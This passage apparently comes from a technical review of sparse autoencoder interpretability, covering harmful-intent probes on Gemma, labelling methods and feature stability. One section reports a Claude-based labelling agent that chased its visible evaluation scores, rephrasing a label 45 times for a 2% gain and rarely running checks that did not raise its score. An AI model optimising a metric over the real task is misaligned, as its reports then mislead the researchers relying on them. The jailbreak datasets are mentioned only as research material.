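Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a measure that does not depend on the cut-off, and their linear probes transferred almost perfectly. Their 2025 post, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, reports an attempt to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model would comply. They expected classifiers built from one or a few meaningful features to generalise better than probes, because a probe has thousands of weights and can more easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

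The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks. The researchers also put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so a classifier couldn't succeed by detecting alarming words alone. They used another 1,014 prompts of the same kinds to test performance on familiar inputs.

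The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections, including one of innocent requests that sound toxic. They used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The test therefore changed the prompts' source, format and jailbreaks together.

The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. OpenAI's figure of 96% for its "toxic persona" feature is a similar measure.

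| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Best single feature | well below the probe | below the probe, though close in some cases |
| Several features together | nearly perfect | below the probe |

No single feature could fit even the training prompts well. Smith and colleagues also tried classifiers with 2 to 50 features, choosing those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They report in their summary that fitting the training prompts took about 20 features, but in their detailed results most of the gap closes from five features upwards. The classifiers with several features lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

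The second row of the table shows that the SAE itself discards useful information. A probe on the reconstruction can use every feature at once, but it still scores 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations. If that difference is in AUROC, the reconstruction probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.1% for the probe on the original activations. The loss on familiar prompts is tiny, so testing only on those would have missed the problem.

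### Would different training text fix the SAE?

Google had trained these SAEs on ordinary text laid out as user prompts, without any of the model's own chat replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had therefore missed features specific to chat, so they trained them further on real chats. Single features improved a lot, and the gap between them and the probe shrank by about half. The loss of the probe on the reconstruction also fell, from 0.048 to 0.039.

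Training new SAEs only on chat data gave similar results, and adding the prompts from the harmful-intent experiment to the SAE's training text made no clear difference. A lack of relevant examples is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the team warns that its comparisons between SAEs were noisy.

Smith and colleagues list several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all. Accidental patterns in the prompts may also have features of their own, in which case using few features doesn't protect against them. The results don't separate these explanations, but the reconstruction loses information, so the SAE is at least partly responsible.

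The team concluded that current SAEs do not isolate the concepts needed for this important task. Because of this and negative results from other groups, they gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexpected behaviour, and see linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor models for unsafe requests.

Smith and colleagues trained their near-perfect probes on a deliberate mixture of disguises and harmless tasks, while each of the unreliable probes in the answerability study was trained on one dataset with one kind of unanswerable question. AUROC also doesn't measure whether a monitor's cut-off for raising an alarm is well placed. A cut-off chosen on familiar prompts could produce many false alarms on new ones even at an AUROC of 0.999.

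### When reading a feature helps

The harmful-intent study includes one case where understanding a feature mattered. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to detect question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only the harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and other accidental differences in format, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before running the comparison.

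Someone who chose features from the data alone would have kept the question-mark feature and seen it fail on harmful questions. The researchers needed only a short description to reject it. This is evidence that descriptions are useful, but the concept was very simple, and they could confirm it by looking at the prompts. The clean-up also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental pattern.

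Researchers can also find such problems without features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods that don't use SAEs. According to Smith and colleagues, one of these methods was to read the texts that a linear probe scores highest.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to Smith and colleagues' conclusions. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable features, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, not how well the SAE splits activations into understandable features. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use.

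That would test labels as well as features. Marks took part in one such test, in which people removed the features that looked related to gender from a classifier meant to recognise professions. The method worked without any data that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

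Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that he would have accepted features that did slightly worse than probes, but that a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts. Both positions can be right. The experiment is good evidence that a person who searches this SAE for one "harmful intent" feature will get a worse detector than a linear probe. Nobody in the experiment used labels to build better classifiers, so it is poor evidence about whether people could.

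Another reader in the same discussion suggested that a model might have its own concept that matches harmful intent in most cases but not all. A feature could represent that concept exactly and still perform worse than a probe trained on human judgements. One way to check would be to test how well the feature predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people classified the prompt.

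### Evidence from other tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on sparse features with other classifiers under harder conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, errors in the given answers and test data unlike the training data. The feature-based classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other classifiers did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, calls the results "substantially more negative" than the team's earlier ones.

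Features have done better in some narrower tests. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers to detect misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues report that features had a slight advantage in that study when the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Heindrich and colleagues add that these classifiers could work well in other languages, but could do worse when the model, the SAE and the classifier were trained on data in different formats. They suggest that the task depends largely on vocabulary, which would make it easier than answerability.

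The interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* that recent evaluations may have undervalued SAEs because they used clean data that changed little between training and testing. This criticism doesn't apply to the answerability study, where the task itself changed. It partly applies to the harmful-intent study, despite the new sources and disguises, because a linear probe scored 0.999 on that test and no other method could do much better.

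Results from steering are more favourable to sparse features. In 2026, researchers developing a defence against attacks on chatbots reported that steering a model with sparse features worked better against unfamiliar types of attack than steering with its dense activations. They chose the features with a statistical test on paired prompts, without using labels. The result therefore supports the claim that some features keep their effect in new situations, but it is not evidence that their labels are accurate.

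A detector has to recognise harmful requests in all their forms, while a steering method needs only a direction that changes the model's behaviour in the right way, so one can succeed where the other fails. Vetter and colleagues' steering experiments provide better evidence for labels, since labels did help to choose the features there.

### Average label scores and frequent features

When researchers judge the labels of a whole SAE, they usually score a random sample of features and take the average. Smith and colleagues argue that this can be misleading, because a feature that fires on every third word then counts as much as one that fires once in a million. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of feature *i*'s label, ω<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of tokens on which the feature fires and *M* is the number of features, the two possible averages are

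$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

Suppose that an SAE has 1,000 features. Of these, 990 fire on 0.1% of tokens each and have labels that score 0.8. The other ten fire on 30% of tokens each and have labels that score 0.1. The uniform average is 0.79, but the average weighted by how often each feature fires is 0.27. About four features fire on a typical token, and three of them belong to the badly labelled ten, so someone who looks up the active features for a sentence would see mostly poor labels.

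Real SAEs show a milder version of this. In the SAEs that Smith and colleagues tested, features that fired more often tended to have lower label scores, so the frequent features that were most robust to paraphrasing may also have the poorest labels. Uniform averages of these scores showed no clear pattern across types of SAE, but weighted averages were lower for nearly all SAEs in which more features fire at once. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

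Smith and colleagues tried to prevent very frequent features by changing the SAE's training penalty. The usual penalty depends only on the total amount of firing, so an SAE can have a few very frequent features if the rest fire rarely. Their version multiplies each feature's penalty by 1 + ω<sub>*i*</sub>/ω<sub>0</sub>, where ω<sub>*i*</sub> is the fraction of tokens on which the feature fires. With ω<sub>0</sub> set at 0.1, the penalty per firing is four times the usual for a feature that fires on 30% of tokens, and 1% higher than usual for one that fires on 0.1%. This removed most of the very frequent features and tended to raise the weighted label scores, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

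Better scores may not mean a better description of the model. One reader pointed out that frequent features might represent something real that takes several dimensions to describe. The reader added that splitting it into rarer pieces could make labels easier to write but describe what the model does less accurately. The researchers agreed this was plausible.

Weighted averages also depend on the text used to measure how often features fire. A feature for polite refusals might fire on one token in 10,000 on web pages and one in 50 in chats. Relative to a feature equally common in both, its label would then get 200 times as much weight in an average for chats as in one for web pages. An average for labels that will be used on chats therefore needs both frequencies and scores from chats. A label that scores 0.8 on web pages may score much lower on chats, and changing only the weights would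 not reveal the difference.

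## Labelling methods that try to cover more of a feature's behaviour

A label can describe a feature correctly and still leave out what sets it apart from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", covers 101 features in two language models. For some of these features, the experts' notes also list algebra, scientific writing, several languages, or a tendency to predict "are" and "were". Someone who sees only the label "plural nouns" would expect the algebra feature to fire on plural nouns in a recipe too.

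McCann measures how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. With *N* features, of which *n<sub>a</sub>* have the label *a*, the information in the labels is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to pick out one feature, and the sum is the average number still needed after reading its label. Suppose four of eight features are labelled "plural nouns", two are labelled "she", and the other two each have a unique label. Picking one feature out of eight takes 3 bits. A reader still needs 2 bits after reading "plural nouns", 1 after "she", and none after a unique label, which averages 1.25 across the eight features. The labels supply the other 1.75 bits. The real labels supply 6.65 of 9.50 bits, which leaves a reader about as uncertain as if they were choosing among seven features.

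These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for a typical SAE. The labels come from a study of circuits, and nearly all of the 15 most common ones concern singular and plural or grammatical gender, so the features overlap more than a random sample would. Over half of the repeated labels also span several layers, where separate features may pass the same information along. McCann accepts that some of this repetition is harmless. (The feature counts for the two models also add up to 747 instead of 722, and the one duplicate that McCann mentions doesn't explain the gap.)

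McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often but did not measure them. Exact repeats may be rarer, because machine-written labels tend to be longer than these labels, which average three words. Near-repeats such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" could still be common, but McCann counts them as different labels.

Two features that share a label and fire on the same test passages get the same detection score, so the score can't reveal that they share a label. McCann proposes testing a label on pairs of texts, where the feature being tested fires on one text and a similar feature fires on the other. A judge model uses the label to pick the text that activates the feature being tested. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50% if it fitted both features equally well, while "plural nouns in algebra" could do much better. Nobody appears to have run this test yet.

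### Revising labels with near misses

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the label "the word *stop*", one such sentence is "The bus stop is closed", and an explainer given this sentence can add the missing condition to the label. The same approach should help with the label "belt" for the feature that responds to "under someone's belt".

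Ma and colleagues also divide each label into components and revise it repeatedly, using a branching search to explore several possible revisions. They report that both changes improve the labels, and that near misses reveal biases in existing labelling methods.

Near misses can only show that a label is too broad, because the feature does not fire on them. If the label is "*stop* after *don't*" but the feature also fires on "won't stop", only a sentence on which the feature fires can show that the label is too narrow. If the near misses come from the same collection as the activating sentences, the method can only correct labels that are already wrong on that collection.

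### Several descriptions for one neuron

When a neuron fires for unrelated reasons, any single phrase has to omit some of them or be vague. PRISM (2025) therefore allows several descriptions, as do Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*. NeuronScope works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads passages that strongly activate the neuron and writes broad descriptions that keep every plausible cue.
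2. It splits these into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #".
3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and the candidate with the highest simulation score wins.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 200 neurons that fire most often in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. It produced about five descriptions per neuron in Llama and two to three in the other models. Rewriting raised the simulation score by about 0.05 in Llama and 0.06 to 0.10 in the others.

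That gain measures only the effect of rewriting, because the comparison was with a version of NeuronScope that skips the last step but still writes several descriptions. It does not show that several descriptions are better than one. Choosing the best of up to 40 candidates also tends to inflate a score unless the final test uses fresh passages. Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope with an existing single-label method only by printing descriptions side by side, without scores.

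The single label for one of these neurons describes it as firing on American towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater, particularly near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the name "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world "irrespective of context, language, or script". The last is far broader than a list of American college towns can support. Given how often features stopped firing on Serbian text, someone would need to test that description in other languages before relying on it.

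The method's final descriptions can also omit part of a neuron's behaviour. For another Llama neuron, one of GPT-4o's first descriptions is about words such as "calculate" and "compute". All six final descriptions are about symbols and fragments of computer code, and none mentions calculation.

The passages come from chatbot conversations and web pages, which gives some protection against the illusion found in BERT. But the scores combine the two sources, and the test passages come from the same sources as the examples. Researchers have suggested giving the explainer examples in several languages, but this hasn't been tested.

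### Describing what a feature does to the output

A label can also describe which words a feature makes the model more likely to produce. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to find these words.

VocabProj uses only the feature's direction. A language model ends with a matrix *W<sub>U</sub>* that turns its last activations into a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. VocabProj applies this matrix directly to the feature's direction **v**:

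$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. An explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description.

TokenChange runs the model on 32 short, randomly chosen prompts, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value. It averages the change in each token's logit over all positions and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

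The paper describes a feature that fires on passages about business competition and makes the model produce words about war. The example below uses invented numbers to show how both methods would find this. The feature's direction is (2, −1), and each word's vector is its row in *W<sub>U</sub>*. The example skips the rescaling step.

| Word | Word's vector | VocabProj score | Logit change at position 1 | Logit change at position 2 | TokenChange score |
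|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | (3, 0) | 6 | +4 | +3 | +3.5 |
| battle | (2, −1) | 5 | +2 | +3 | +2.5 |
| price | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| tea | (−1, 1) | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

For "war", VocabProj computes 2 × 3 + (−1) × 0 = 6. The logit for "war" might rise from 2 to 6 at one position and from 1 to 4 at the other, so TokenChange averages +4 and +3 to get +3.5. Both methods rank "war" and "battle" highest, so the explainer might write "war and conflict". From the activating passages, it would write "competition between companies". A reader needs both labels to guess that the feature leads to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

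Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary labels on two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge model reads three sets of text, one generated while the researchers amplify the feature and the others while they amplify each of two random features. The description passes if the judge picks the feature's set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

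These are the pass rates for one group of SAEs from each of two models:

| Basis of the description | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| All three kinds of evidence, one description | 62.7% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 47.2% |
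| All three descriptions joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% | 42.4% | 46.9% |

On other SAEs and neurons, the output-based methods beat ordinary labels on the output test by much more, sometimes by 15 points or more. Here the differences on that test are mostly within the margin of error, which is two to three points for each figure. Combining all the evidence gives a clearer gain of 6 points on the input test for Llama and 16 for GPT-2.

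Part of that gain may come from longer descriptions. A description can pass the input test even if only one of the five sentences Gemini writes from it activates the feature, as long as no sentence in the other set does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description makes this more likely because it gives Gemini more to write about. The input test is much easier to pass than the audit of GPT-2 XL, which counted every fitting word that failed to activate the neuron.

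VocabProj uses no text, so an unrepresentative probing dataset can't distort its results. For the same reason, it might show that a feature promotes words about war, but not whether the feature fires on a Serbian article about a trade dispute. Both methods also describe features in terms of the model's vocabulary, which works badly for a feature that tracks something like a token's position. However, to label all the neurons in the feed-forward layers of Gemma 2 2B, they need roughly 140 to 390 times less computation than labelling based on Neuronpedia's 25,000 passages.

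#### Waking up silent features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested very unusual inputs, using 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as dead because they had never fired on its sample of text. For each feature, they made up to 1,600 prompts from the output-based descriptions and the tokens behind them. In SAEs on the model's main stream of activations, 62% of these features fired on at least one of their prompts, compared with 9.1% in SAEs on its feed-forward layers.

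One revived feature, whose output-based description was about players and gameplay, fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives. Neuronpedia had no activating passages for it, so a label written from those passages couldn't have mentioned gameplay.

Most of the other successes are harder to interpret. In 73% of them, the prompt that worked was a single token after the marker that starts every text. The researchers report no comparison with random tokens, so some features might have fired within 1,600 attempts whatever the prompts contained. The experiment shows that a feature can be labelled "dead" because the probing dataset lacks text that activates it, but it gives weaker evidence that the descriptions predict when these features fire.

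### Agents that test their own labels

In one step of OpenAI's 2023 procedure, GPT-4 tried to generate counterexamples to its labels. An agent can repeat this step many times. It proposes a label, writes inputs to test it, observes the activations and revises the label.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent after checking labels from EleutherAI's pipeline, now called Delphi, for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B. They judged 19 of the labels inadequate. Seven had the wrong scope or ignored weaker activations, seven described inputs although the feature was mainly about the next word, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One wrong label was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

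The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that shouldn't, pairs that differ in one respect, and sentences meant to disprove its current label. It can also look at weaker activations and amplify the feature to see what the model writes. In one test, sentences about music videos did not activate the feature, which showed that the word "video" was not enough and suggested that the feature responds to recorded evidence.

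On 27 features, the agent's labels scored slightly below Delphi's. Labels written by expert researchers, who used Neuronpedia to test prompts and amplify features, scored much lower. The embedding score in the table compares texts numerically to measure whether a label is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to other passages.

| Author of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
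|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels are more accurate and score lower for that reason. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The longer label still applies to every passage containing "so far", so its lower score probably comes from how the judge model used it. The embedding scores support this explanation, because the experts did almost as well as the machines when no judge had to apply the label as a rule.

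The agent saw its scores while it worked, and they shaped its behaviour. On one feature it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating further. It rarely amplified features, because knowing their effects on the output did not raise its scores. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both the agent and Delphi.

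The agent could test inputs very unlike the probing dataset, but the final scores used passages from that dataset. A label would therefore gain nothing for correctly describing the feature on unusual inputs, and might lose points for being longer. Scoring the three sets of labels on new kinds of text would show whether the agent's investigation was worthwhile. The investigation is expensive, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or about $6,400 to $27,900 for all 16,384 features in the SAE.

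### Models trained to put activations into words

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without any activating passages. They add the direction to the model's activations while it reads a fixed prompt asking for a description, and the model then writes the label. If **h** is the activation at one token of the prompt, the new activation is

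$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Here **v** is the feature's direction, *n̄* is the average length of the activations at the tokens where the researchers add **v**, and α sets the strength. With α at 0.2 and an average length of 100, they add a vector of length 20 in the feature's direction.

An untrained model seldom produces a useful label this way. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the layers after the insertion point on up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, after a judge model had removed labels that were too vague or didn't fit their examples. They tested the model on features it had not seen, and a judge model decided whether the trained model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's.

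For layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the trained model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on 52.3% of features that met the training standard and 56.1% of those that met a stricter one. The untrained model's labels agreed on less than 2% of either set. The trained model's agreement rate reached 80.5% on the lowest-numbered features, which the SAE's training method makes especially important for reconstruction. For layer 53, which had half as many training examples, its agreement rate on the stricter set was 24.5%.

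The method carries over to some other SAEs without new labels. On a smaller SAE for the same layer, agreement was 64.4% and 65.9% on the two main sets. Meng and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the activations of a smaller Gemma model, so that the large model could label the smaller one's features. For a one-billion-parameter model, this worked slightly better than training the small model to label its own features, but agreement was still below 20% on the main sets.

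The trained model's labels can be more specific than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that fires most strongly on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's is "forever". When the researchers inserted the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the model wrote "love of coffee", so it doesn't just retrieve a memorised label for each direction.

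Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't mean a label is correct. Although the model never sees an activating passage, it learns from Neuronpedia's labels and may copy their omissions. The test also included only features with clear, well-supported labels, which excludes many of the difficult cases. The researchers didn't check the new labels against activations on any other kind of text, so the transfer between SAEs shows only that the model can label more features.

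Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, also from 2026, describe a model's whole activation at a token instead of a single feature. Neuronpedia offers labels made by giving a feature's direction to the part that writes the descriptions, but calls this method "super unscientific" because that part learned to describe whole activations.

A small 2026 experiment used the autoencoder as intended. The researcher found the five passages that most strongly activated each of 40 features from layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. The autoencoder described the model's activation at the token where the feature peaked in each passage, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the five descriptions into a label. For comparison, Claude also wrote ordinary labels directly from the passages. The researcher tested the labels on the passages ranked 6th to 15th by activation, mixed with passages that activate other features.

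Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, so the experiment doesn't show that the autoencoder's labels are worse than ordinary ones. One feature's top three passages were about selling goods on the website Redbubble, and its ordinary label mentioned Redbubble. The fourth passage looked like a page from a honey shop, the seventh was about a software fix, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. The autoencoder's label, about guides to selling products online, fits the honey shop but not the software fix or the bandit.

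The experiment's author doubted the scoring as well as the labels. The author thought that dividing the passages by rank made the test unfair, because labels based on five top passages were likely to miss weaker activations. The author also questioned whether passages are the right standard for judging a feature two thirds of the way through the model, because its meaning may no longer be visible in the words.

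The set-up may also have a problem, since Delphi's ordinary labels scored over 80% in the agent experiment. The two experiments used different models and layers, and the features here may be unusually hard to label. Labelling and scoring the same 40 features with examples from the full range of activations would help to settle this.

The autoencoder also has difficulty because an activation reflects everything the model represents at that token, and the feature may be only a small part of it. Some of the resulting labels, such as "truncated phrases requiring completion", would fit almost any point in a text, because the model reads from left to right and has not yet seen how the passage continues.

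### Judging features without labels

If a feature scores badly, the cause may be the feature, the label or the judge. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid using a label. They count a feature as interpretable if someone who has seen texts that activate it can tell other activating texts from non-activating ones, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

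In the main test, a person or a language model reads five short passages, four that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't. Every passage has some words highlighted, and in the intruder these are chosen at random. For example, four passages might mention "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat", "2 g of sand" and "60 mg", while the fifth is about a dog on a walk. The score is how often the reader picks the intruder, and guessing would give 20%.

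The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features of a small model, SmolLM2, and picked the intruder 64% of the time. They did better on strong activations, reaching 78% in the highest tenth of the range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated closely with theirs (0.83), although Claude's were usually slightly lower. The human scores correlated much less with detection scores (0.48), so how well people can see a feature's pattern is only loosely related to how well its label does on detection.

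Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. In this version, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder activates it at a different strength. If strong and weak activations had the same meaning, readers would have to guess and would be right about 20% of the time. When the intruder was one of the weakest activations and the others were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time, which means many features look different when they activate weakly. It found a strong activation among weak ones only about 13% of the time. Differences between strong and weak activations may help explain why labels written from top examples do worse on weak ones.

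Their faster test replaces the language model with a small program that turns each passage into a list of numbers. The test checks whether an activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. Once the program had further training for this task, the test's scores correlated with the human scores about as well as a language model's intruder scores did.

All the passages came from the text used to train the SAE, so a high score is not evidence about other kinds of text. The intruder test would be easy to adapt. A reader could see four English passages that activate a feature, then choose which of two Serbian passages also activates it. If readers usually choose correctly, the feature's pattern carries over between the languages, however the feature is labelled. A method like this can't replace labels entirely, because people need words to search a directory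 such as Neuronpedia.

### Features that depend on the random start

Better labels can't make up for a feature that exists only because of how one SAE's training happened to begin. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. Each had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. If this happens in *X* of the other 95 SAEs, the feature's estimated chance of recurring is

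$$\hat{p} = \frac{X}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The researchers call a feature stable if *p̂* is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

Stable features had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among them. They also fired more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Frequency alone probably doesn't explain their better scores, because features that fired more often in Smith and colleagues' SAEs tended to have worse labels.

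The labels of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. An unstable feature is therefore more likely to respond to the form of the text, such as part of a word, capital letters or punctuation. GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency.

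The unstable features aren't simply noise. Taken together, they cover much the same region of GPT-2's activation space in each SAE, but each SAE divides it up differently. Suppose that this region has three dimensions, and one SAE's features point along its three axes. Another SAE might use the directions

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\,2,\,2)$$

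These also have length 1, are at right angles to one another and cover the same three dimensions. But the highest cosine similarity between any of them and an axis is 2/3, or about 0.67, which is below the cut-off. So none of the first SAE's features recurs in the second, although both SAEs represent the same region.

A label for one of these features might be accurate on every text and still describe only one of many possible ways to divide the region. Retraining the SAE would produce no feature that matched the label. Counterexamples, extra descriptions and agents can't fix this because they all start from the features of a single SAE.

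Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one. They did not test whether the labels of recurring features are also more reliable on unusual text. Running tests like Karne's separately on features that recur and features that don't would show whether failure to recur is a useful sign of an unreliable label.
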